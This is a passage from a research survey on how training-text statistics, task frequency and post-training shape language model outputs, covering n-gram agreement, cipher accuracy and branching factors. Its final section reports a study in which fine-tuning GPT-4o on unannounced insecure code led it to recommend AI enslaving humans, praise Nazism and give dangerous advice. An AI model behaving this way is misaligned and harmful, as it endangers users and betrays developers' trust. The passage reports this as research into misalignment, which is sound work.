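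Choosing the best rule in hindsight can also make agreement look better than it is. If the set included one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its token a probability of one, the best rule would always match the model's top choice. Nguyen replies that such crude rules would usually be far from the model's full distribution, whereas his rules got closer as he allowed more context. The best rule's average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven on TinyStories, and from 0.77 to 0.39 on Wikipedia. This answers the objection, but 0.39 is still large, because it means the best rule misplaces almost two fifths of the model's probability on average.

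Nguyen also looked for a way to tell which predictions the rules describe well. He trained five models on TinyStories, changing only the order of the training text, and compared their predictions after about 6,000 seven-token contexts. When the five models gave similar distributions, some rule with an unbroken context was usually close to all of them, even if the full seven-token context was rare. The number of times a context occurred was a less reliable sign. Among contexts that occurred only once, some predictions were close to what one would expect from the training text, while others were almost entirely different. He found the same pattern on Wikipedia.

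No single rule can be close to five models that disagree, so half of this finding is automatic. The other half, that stable predictions tend to follow some count, is informative. It could help with forecasting, but a forecaster would have to train several models to learn which predictions are stable, and would still have to find the right rule.

### One formula for every word

Regression applies the same formula to every word instead of choosing a new rule for each prediction. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter architecture. They saved 222 copies of each model over the course of training, called checkpoints, and recorded the negative log-probability that each checkpoint assigned to each of a million tokens of unseen text.

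The models' predictions were most similar to plain word frequencies after about 1,000 of the million training steps. Their similarity to 2-grams peaked next, followed by 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams. The models' output changed accordingly. After 100 steps, 99.8% of it was "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, the models mostly completed sentences coherently. Late in training, a token's frequency and its 5-gram probability together explained about 59% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. Adding four more properties, such as the length of the context and the part of speech, raised this only to 61%.

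Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this approach on a much wider range of models. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but they also included Mamba and RWKV, a modern design that, like the LSTM, reads text one token at a time. The formula was:

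log p(word) ≈ a + b × log(frequency) + c × log(5-gram probability) + d × similarity

The similarity term measures how close the word is in meaning to the words before it by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words people use in similar contexts. "Surgeon" would score highly after a sentence about a hospital, even if the exact sequence were new. The researchers fitted a, b, c and d separately for each checkpoint, using about 78,000 words in sentences that aren't in the models' training text.

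The headline result is that these three properties explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. That figure comes from an early phase of training, when word frequency had its greatest influence. At that stage a model gives each word a probability close to its overall frequency, almost regardless of context, so a formula that includes frequency is almost certain to fit well. The best fit was between 86% and 98%, depending on the model.

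As training went on, word frequency became less influential and 5-gram probability more so. The fit fell sharply, then levelled off in models with fewer than about 500 million parameters. It fell furthest in the largest models. Across all the models, the fit was below 50% only during the first few dozen training steps (up to 128 in the smallest model), before they had learned even word frequencies.

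Explaining half of the variance still leaves large errors. If a model's log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 3 nats from word to word, the formula's errors would have a standard deviation of 3 × √0.5, or about 2.1 nats. A typical predicted probability could then be wrong by a factor of eight.

The fitted formula worked almost as well on about 39,000 further words. It is therefore a forecast in a sense that Nguyen's best rules are not, although fitting it requires running the model on many other words first. It forecasts the probability the model gives to the word a person actually wrote, not which word the model ranks first.

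The fit hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues took the n-gram counts from a corpus the model had not been trained on. The formula seems to capture general regularities of English rather than anything specific to one model's training text. The larger models gave less weight to frequency and more to 5-gram probability. However, *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares the two rankings directly and finds a weaker match with 5-grams in larger models.

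Even if n-gram counts predict a model's next word well, the model may not compute n-gram probabilities internally. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) provides more direct evidence for the simplest case, where the prediction depends on the last token alone. It identifies parameters inside transformers that are necessary and sufficient for these predictions.

### What the counts leave out

In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the final log-probabilities from pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.98, so the runs shared about 96% of their variance. Frequency and 5-grams explained only 59% of the variance. Most of what the formula misses must therefore come from something that all five models learned from the text, rather than from chance.

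Similar statistics on a larger scale may account for some of what word-sequence counts and word vectors leave unexplained. Michaelov and colleagues stopped at 5-grams and used word vectors that are the same in every sentence, so they would have missed longer sequences and finer differences in meaning.

Models also copy patterns from the context. If a story introduces a character called Tilda Brookbank, a model is likely to predict "Brookbank" the next time it reads "Tilda", even if that name never occurs in the training text. Corpus counts can't predict this. The best-known mechanism behind it is the induction head, a circuit that searches the context for an earlier match and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* proves that such a circuit can also combine evidence from long and short matches, much as classical n-gram methods combine their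 counts. Some of the predictions that corpus counts miss may therefore come from counting sequences in the prompt.

Models can copy meaning as well as exact words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second set of induction heads that copy the meaning of whole words. Models use these heads when they translate a word. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy single tokens, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

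The timing fits this explanation. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that such heads appear only after a model has learned n-grams from its training text. In their own results, the largest models' predictions moved furthest from the formula's during the phase when those models started to outperform smaller ones on standard tests. The researchers suspect the predictions then depend on more complex cues, but they didn't measure how much copying or any other cue contributes.

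Nguyen also doubts that literal rules can account for current models. His example is a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, which requires a more abstract grasp of language than matching tokens does. He speculates that rules about categories of words might do better, but nobody has yet written such rules.

### Tracing outputs to the training text

Researchers can also use an index of the training text to search for passages from a finished output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which does this for models from the Allen Institute for AI, including an assistant with 32 billion parameters. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens, covering every stage of the assistant's training, in about 4.5 seconds per reply. The tool finds the longest passages of the reply that occur word for word in the training text, keeps those with the least common tokens, and shows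 up to ten training documents that contain each passage. In one reply, it matched a statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair.

The researchers warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. The model might have written the same words without it. A match is also found after the model has written the output, so it shows that the sequence occurred in the corpus, but not that the model was likely to choose it over the other sequences there.

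*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measures how much of a model's output occurs word for word in its training text, using three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters whose full training text is public. In outputs of up to 256 tokens, the longest passage that also occurred in the training text averaged only 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was an ordinary sentence not found in that text, and 25 to 32 when the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document. Ordinary sentences produced a copied output of 50 tokens or more at most 3 times in 10,000.

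The results differed when the prompt was empty or a single common word. The models then copied about as much as they did after the start of a training document, and sometimes more. Most of the copied text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the corpus. A very high count can therefore help predict a whole output, but mainly for standard text like this.

An exact search misses many near-copies. As *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out, a curly quotation mark or a moved line break produces a different token sequence, so a count is only a minimum. Renaming variables in code has the same effect. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables, because the new names broke the match into short fragments that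 many programs share.

A model can produce a word sequence even if its count in the training text is zero. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 passages that a one-billion-parameter model could complete word for word and removed every exact copy from the training text. A model trained on the remaining text still completed a substantial share of the passages. Many of the passages the original model could complete were licences and other standard text, so similar versions probably remained in the training text.

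### Which models researchers have tested

Researchers have compared models' probabilities with counts from the models' own training text only for base models, most of them small. Nguyen tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues used only the 124-million-parameter size. Michaelov and colleagues tested models of up to 12 billion parameters, but their Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters and little training. The infini-gram experiments included the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, but its counts came from public collections rather than its own training text.

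None of these studies tested how well counts predict the next-token probabilities of an assistant or a reasoning model. OLMoTrace covers an assistant, but it only finds matching passages. Outsiders can't run such a test on the leading commercial models because their training text isn't public. Barmina and colleagues note that the training text of most models with downloadable parameters isn't public either.

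The results from small models also show no clear trend to extrapolate. Between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, agreement between Nguyen's best rules and his models rose only from 77.9% to 78.2% on TinyStories and from 63.8% to 65.0% on Wikipedia. But the regression by Michaelov and colleagues fitted their largest models worst.

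## How the frequency of tasks and answers affects accuracy

Counts of word sequences help little with a new prompt, but coarser statistics may still be useful. A model may be right more often if its training text contains many examples of the task, or if the correct answer is the kind of sentence people often write. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) derived both predictions from the training objective, which is to predict each word from the ones before it ("autoregression"). They then tested these predictions on tasks where probability should not matter.

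### The argument from Bayes' rule

Most of these tasks, such as decoding a cipher, have exactly one correct answer. A simple program decodes any message equally well, whether it is a plausible sentence or gibberish. A language model instead gives every possible answer a probability, which Bayes' rule splits into two factors:

p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) × p(output)

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the answer fits the encoded text. The second, the prior, is the probability of the answer as text on its own. For a perfect decoder, the likelihood would be zero for every answer except the correct one, so the prior wouldn't matter. But a trained model only approximates the likelihood, so some wrong answers have a likelihood above zero, and the prior makes the model more likely to output those that are more probable as text.

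One of the encoded sentences was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the encoded text fits "chanted" 100 times better than "changed", but that "changed" is 500 times more probable in this sentence. The wrong sentence is then five times as probable as the right one. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, did answer "changed".

Rare tasks should also be harder. A model trained on few examples of a task estimates the likelihood less accurately, so the prior has more influence. McCoy and colleagues expected the probability of the input to matter less, because neural networks usually handle new inputs well when the task is familiar.

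Bayes' rule predicts these effects only if we also assume that models estimate the likelihood badly enough for the prior to decide some cases. This assumption is needed because the rule holds for any probabilities, including those of a perfect decoder. The argument also predicts only which cases are harder, so a model may still solve them.

### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" People use a shift of 13 online to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, although the two are equally complex.

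To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues encoded three kinds of message:

| Message | How they made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | took a sentence from a news service | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Less probable | replaced some words with unlikely ones that fit the grammar | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
| Improbable | shuffled all but the first and last words | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

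With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable messages but only 13% of the improbable ones. Its accuracy was at least 50% for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% for all the others. Anthropic's Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts too, but its accuracy still rose sharply at 13. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and had to answer directly. When asked to work step by step, GPT-4 did much better overall, but common shifts and probable messages remained easier.

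A shift of 13 has one advantage over a shift of 12. Because 13 is half of 26, shifting forwards and backwards gives the same result, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction still finds the message. But this advantage doesn't apply to shifts of 1 and 3, and GPT-4 nearly always failed with a shift of 2, which should be no harder than 3. Rare words also can't explain all of the effect of answer probability, because the improbable messages contain the same words as the less probable ones.

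Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in December 2024. They used 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. GPT-4o wrote out the letter substitutions before answering. The table shows how many texts it decoded without any error:

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
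| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The common shift helped only with English words. Each figure comes from 25 texts, so the differences in the bottom row could easily be chance. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised the encoded forms of some English words. Another of their prompts, used for encoding as well as decoding, asked for a table of letter substitutions before the answer. Every well-formed table GPT-4o wrote was correct, but it often failed to apply the substitutions for a rare shift. With English words, it got 80% of the answers right for a shift of 3 and only 2% for a shift of 9.

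### Is the rare task also the harder one?

It is hard to test whether frequency itself affects accuracy, because people may write about easy things more often. McCoy and colleagues therefore compared common and rare versions of several other tasks. In one task, the common version multiplies a number by 9/5 and adds 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare version multiplies by 7/5 and adds 31. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did reasonably well on the common version and poorly on the rare one. All five models tested were better at alphabetical sorting than at reverse alphabetical sorting, which the researchers estimate is 150 times rarer in web text.

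Finding the second letter of each word in a list arguably takes more work than finding the first, so the large gap between those tasks is weaker evidence that frequency affects accuracy. The versions of Pig Latin are more closely matched. In this game, players move the opening consonants of a word to its end and add "-ay", but they disagree about what to add to a word that begins with a vowel. In the Pile, the researchers found 68 mentions of the "-way" version, 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay", 8 of "-hay" and none of "-say". Accuracy at writing Pig Latin broadly followed these counts, though the effect was not statistically significant for Llama 3. GPT-4 got 42% right with the most common version and 23% with a rare one, although most words are the same in both.

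Counting the words in a list is another way to separate frequency from difficulty. Longer lists are harder to count, and larger numbers are also rarer in text, but GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is (0.84 in absolute value) than with its size (0.70). Models often did better when the answer was a multiple of ten, so they might count 30 words correctly but fail with 29.

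All these frequencies come from public collections rather than from the models' own training text. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a programming test, uses a less direct measure, the number of public code repositories in each language. Its five obscure languages have between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer repositories than Python. These languages also work in unusual ways, so a low score could reflect rarity, difficulty or both. The same problem affects the Bacon cipher, which *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls rare in training text. A message in this cipher takes about eight times as many tokens as the original, compared with about 2.5 times for a shift cipher, so a model has many more chances to make a mistake.

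### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their steps and are trained with rewards for correct answers, which might free them from these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers gave some of their tasks to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

o1-preview decoded 92% of the shift-cipher messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. It was also more accurate on probable answers when it decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words or swapped articles with the words before them. But it was about equally accurate on the common and rare versions of five tasks on which earlier models had large gaps. For instance, it correctly formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time.

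A test can't show a difference between two tasks if the model gets nearly everything right on both, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They asked o1-preview to sort words that all began with "i", so that it had to compare at least the second letters. It now did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. They also found a gap in accuracy between shifts of 13 and 12 when they used less probable messages.

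A task can require more reasoning without making a model less accurate, so the amount of reasoning is another measure of difficulty. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning text but reported its length in tokens. On all four tasks with probable and improbable answers, the model tended to use more tokens for the improbable ones. It also used far more tokens for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, although its accuracy hardly differed. For the other three pairs of common and rare tasks, the lengths were almost the same.

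McCoy and colleagues suggest two explanations for the remaining effect. The model still generates its reasoning token by token, which may favour probable text at each step, or it may be more likely to follow lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers. They couldn't test either because the reasoning was hidden.

Task frequency had even less effect on o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested it on 25 encoded seven-letter words for each of the 25 possible shifts. With a simple instruction to work step by step, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting decoded 98.4% of the words, making 10 errors in 625. Even if all ten occurred with the 22 less common shifts, accuracy on those shifts would still be 98.2%. GPT-4o decoded 79.5% with the same instruction. Changing the prompt affected o3-mini's accuracy far more than rarity did.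 A different prompt reduced its score to 24.6%, apparently mainly because the answers were in the wrong format.

Task frequency thus now has almost no effect on accuracy for short, probable words. But Chen and colleagues took all their words from the most probable group, so their result doesn't show whether improbable answers still cause more errors. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* also found that o4-mini, another reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o on the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet and is rarer than a shift cipher. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better still without being a reasoning model, so reasoning training isn't the only thing that helps with rare tasks.

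### Facts and strong associations

No rule lets a model work out a person's birthday from their name, so it has to have learned the date. Recalling birthdays was the only task where the probability of the input had a large effect on all five models in the 2024 experiments. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) had already found that models were more accurate at arithmetic when the numbers were common in the training text, and Kandpal and colleagues (2023) had found that factual accuracy rose with the number of relevant training documents. These studies used public corpora, so the counts came from the models' training text or close substitutes for it.

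Reasoning can't recover a missing fact, but it may help a model use facts it has learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in much newer models in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists, then added one fact to each description that ruled out one of the two. Each model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. They separately asked each model about the facts needed to decide.

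| Model | Reasoning | Errors on all questions | Errors when it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | none | 37.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | yes | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 6.3% |

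Guessing would be wrong about half the time. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rate is hard to interpret because the researchers used Gemini to write the questions. When they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. So the models could compare facts given in the prompt, but they sometimes failed to retrieve and use facts they had learned.

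Hu and colleagues explain the errors by frequency. If the training text links a name strongly to a topic, the link can outweigh a statement that rules the name out. For example, if the question is which physicist did *not* formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, the right answer is Fermi, but "special relativity" is strongly associated with Einstein. Hu and colleagues prove that the more frequent association determines the answer under certain conditions. One condition is that the prompt doesn't change the relative probability of the two candidates, which excludes most of what could have favoured the right answer. The proof therefore assumes that the model ignores the evidence, and doesn't explain why it would.

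The researchers' data also rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that models just favor the more famous scientist. They measured fame by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of the questions, and every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others. Perhaps models have learned more reliable facts about famous people, which makes them easier to rule out. The researchers conclude that links between a person and a particular field or award matter more than fame, but they couldn't count these links because the training text isn't public.

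Conflicts with familiar facts can also make models trained for reasoning less accurate. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models of this kind on reasoning from premises that contradict common knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 64.2% to 36.0%.

### Predicting test scores from the mix of training text

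A developer may want to predict a model's score on a whole test rather than its accuracy on one task. The usual method starts from scale, meaning the number of parameters and training tokens. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) examined how much information about the training mix and other design choices improves the prediction. They collected data on 92 base models, fitted a predictor to two thirds of them at a time, and tested it on the remaining third. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the tests. The baseline always predicts the median score of the models used for fitting.

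| Test | Baseline | Scale only | Scale and other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Across all the tests, the extra features reduced the error by between 3% and 28%. Scale was the strongest influence, and most of the other influential features concerned the training text. Models trained on a larger share of code scored better on programming but worse on several language tests, and a share of 15% to 25% seemed to balance the two. A correlation across existing models can't alone show that the mix caused the scores, because developers who choose more code may differ in other ways, but training models with 460 million parameters on different mixes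 gave broadly the same result. The predictor can't extrapolate to models much larger than those it was fitted to.

Many developers don't publish their training mix, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from the models' output. They had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts with no prompt and sorted the texts into categories such as web pages, books and code. Where the true mix was known, the share of web text in the output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in the training text. Finer features such as sentence structure matched less well. In aggregate, an unprompted base model writes roughly the kinds of text it was trained on.

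### From error rates to particular answers

HumanEval has 164 problems, so an average error of 6.9 points is about 11 problems. Even a perfect prediction of the score wouldn't identify which problems the model will solve or what code it will write. Similarly, a task's frequency can indicate that a model will fail more often, but not which wrong answer it will give.

When McCoy and colleagues encoded sentences like the one with "chanted", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. Someone who knew the message could have predicted this error by looking for a similar, more ordinary sentence. But for a message about a university professor, encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. According to the Bayesian argument, a model that can barely decode a message will tend to produce common text, such as a famous quotation,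 but the argument doesn't explain why it would produce that speech rather than some other well-known text.

Frequency predicts which cases will have higher error rates better than it predicts the rates themselves. Someone who had seen only GPT-4's results would have correctly expected o1-preview to do worse on improbable messages than on probable ones, but would have greatly underestimated how many improbable messages it could decode.

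## How training after pretraining changes what a model says

Pretraining moves a model towards the distribution of its training text, but an assistant's users usually want something other than typical text. Wagner and Abend separate three things a user may want, each of which calls for a different probability distribution: a continuation of a text, the best response to a request, or the chance that some event will happen.

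### One coin, three distributions

Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and that people who write about such tosses mention heads more often than it occurs, so that 70% of their sentences say heads. (Both figures are invented.) An ideal model would then do this:

| Task | Prompt | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | "I tossed the coin and it landed on" | "heads" with probability 0.7 |
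| Give the best response | "I tossed the coin. Guess how it landed." | "heads" with probability 1 |
| Report the chance of the event | "How likely is this coin to land heads?" | "60%" with probability 1 |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses heads 60% of the time and tails otherwise is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model trained to be right should therefore always say heads. Its probability of saying heads is then one, which matches neither the coin nor the training text. If the user instead asks for the chance of heads, the model should answer "60%" with a probability close to one, so the model's probability still doesn't measure the coin's chance of landing heads.

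The probabilities in the text and those of the event agree only if writers see the outcome and always report it faithfully.

In a second example, a base model given "The keys to the cabinet" should assign "are" a probability equal to the share of times people continue that way. If a user instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the right answer is "are" every time, provided it is the most common continuation. Shanahan describes users as asking which words are most likely to follow, but a base model that continues a text isn't really answering that question, because if it were, it would always write the most common word.

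The difference matters more when people disagree. Wagner and Abend use a survey of American adults in which roughly one in ten thought the Earth was flat. A model that reproduced this spread of opinion would tell one user in ten, perhaps quite confidently, that the Earth is flat, while a model that gave the best response would tell everyone that it is round and might add that some people disagree. They cite Lake and colleagues (2024), where preference-trained models had shifted toward the second behavior, gathering the relevant information into one reply. Knowing how common each opinion is in the training text would then help little in predicting what an assistant says about it.

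A base model can also shift in this direction without any post-training. In ordinary text, a question is often followed by someone's attempt at the right answer, so the training distribution itself may be concentrated on one answer. A few worked examples in the prompt make this even more likely. Wagner and Abend therefore warn against treating every loss of variety as damage from post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but trains the model on example responses that the developer selected for being helpful. This shifts the model's predictions towards the statistics of those responses.

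### What a reward does to the probabilities

Reinforcement learning works differently, because it doesn't give the model a text to match. A reward r(y) scores each response y to a prompt, often using a second model that researchers have trained on human ratings. A model that did nothing but maximise its average reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the penalty is the KL divergence, training maximises

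Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p_base(y)]

where p_base is the starting model's distribution over whole responses and b is the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

p*(y) = p_base(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = b ln [p*(y) / p_base(y)] + b ln Z, and substitute it into the objective. The terms in p_base cancel, which leaves

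b ln Z − b Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p*(y)]

The sum is the KL divergence of p from p*, which is lowest when p equals p*, so no distribution does better than p*.

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second answer earns 1 more unit of reward than the first. The last column of the table gives the exponential of the entropy, a measure of the effective number of answers. It is 2 if both answers are equally likely and 1 if the model always gives the same one.

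| Penalty strength b | First answer | Second answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 60% | 40% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 35.6% | 64.4% | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 16.9% | 83.1% | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.007% | 99.993% | 1.00 |

With a weak penalty, training turns a modest preference into near-certainty, and this can happen even to an answer that the starting model would almost never give. If an answer has a probability of one in a million and earns a reward 1 higher than every other answer, training to the optimum raises its probability to about 2% at b = 0.1 and to 99.8% at b = 0.05. Even exact knowledge of the base model's probabilities is therefore not enough to predict the result without the rewards and the penalty.

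The formula also shows what should survive. For any two responses,

p*(y₁) / p*(y₂) = p_base(y₁) / p_base(y₂) × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / b)

If two responses earn the same reward, their relative odds don't change. Responses that differ only in wording no rater cares about should therefore keep their relative odds. When the starting model has already had supervised fine-tuning, as is common, those odds come partly from the example responses.

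The formula is a guide to the direction of the change and to how strongly the change depends on b. Real training doesn't reach the optimum exactly, and the formula doesn't cover prompts that never come up in training.

### Fewer ways to continue

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much post-training narrows the output of real models. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of next tokens at each step:

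branching factor = exp(entropy of the whole output ÷ number of tokens)

A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4. The researchers estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled outputs per prompt, mainly with Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories. At each step they kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, so their results don't show what happened to rare outputs.

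The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the corresponding assistants. The gap was widest at the start of the output, where post-training reduced the branching factor from 12 to 1.2 in some cases. Post-training had a much larger effect than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

The stage that caused more of the narrowing varied by model. For stories written by the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference tuning by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In another set of models, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and two different methods of training on preferences each brought it down to 2.17. A variant that kept collecting preferences on the model's latest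 outputs preserved more variety. These comparisons cover only a few training recipes, so they don't establish that one stage generally matters more.

Even a strongly narrowed model can produce a great many different outputs. If its branching factor were 1.2 at every token, there would effectively be 1.2^100, or about 80 million, possible replies of a hundred tokens. With a branching factor of 2.17, there would be about 4 × 10^33.

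Some of the narrowing within a reply occurs without post-training. The branching factor usually fell as an output got longer, in base models as well as assistants, and even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. A model apparently becomes more predictable as it builds on its own text, and post-training lowers the branching factor it starts from.

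A narrower distribution should also make the sampling settings matter less, since there are fewer alternatives to draw. On science and mathematics questions, looser settings reduced the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model from 78.0% to 63.5%, but reduced the assistant's accuracy only from 78.5% to 75.9%. This difference was less clear in smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant dropped from 63.0% to 50.5%, while its base model dropped from 54.0% to 37.0%.

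Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model toward continuations it had already learned in pretraining. To test this, they generated text with the 70-billion-parameter base model, but took a single word from a much smaller assistant model wherever the base model's prediction was very uncertain. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor then dropped, so an opening such as "Sure" may be enough to make the base model continue like an assistant. Part of the drop may be automatic, because the substitutions were made exactly where the base model had many options. But the base model generated the rest of the text, so it must already have been able to continue in this narrower way.

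This fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that o1-preview, after extensive reinforcement learning, was still more accurate when the right answer was probable text. Neither result shows how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

The changes described so far are broadly what a developer would expect from the examples and rewards. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the examples don't cover.

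In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Each reply was code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation, and the requests didn't mention security. Anyone who had examined the data could have predicted that the fine-tuned model would write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time on new programming requests.

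The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o filtered out incoherent answers and rated the rest for harm. The researchers classed 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The misaligned answers included recommendations that AI enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

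The researchers trained several other models to find out what had caused the broad misalignment. They trained one on very similar examples with secure code, and another on the same insecure code but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same general hostility, whereas the original insecure-code model usually refused explicit requests for harm.

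The comparison with requested insecure code is the most useful one for prediction. The two datasets have identical replies but differ in whether the user asked for insecure code, so counting words or patterns in the replies could not distinguish the dataset that causes misalignment from the one that doesn't.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training data implies. Someone who adds security flaws to a stranger's code without mentioning them is either careless or malicious. If a model has learned in pretraining that people who are malicious in one way are also malicious in others, then training it to write such code could make a malicious character more probable in general. As some evidence for this, they cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened the feature, which then became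 active on questions unrelated to code.

On this explanation, the result follows from the statistics of the pretraining text at a very abstract level, but the explanation came in hindsight. Betley and colleagues report that the result surprised even researchers in the field. Nobody could have predicted it from the fine-tuning loss either, because a model that writes bad code but is otherwise harmless can fit the 6,000 examples as well as one that is hostile everywhere. This is a case of the non-identifiability discussed earlier.

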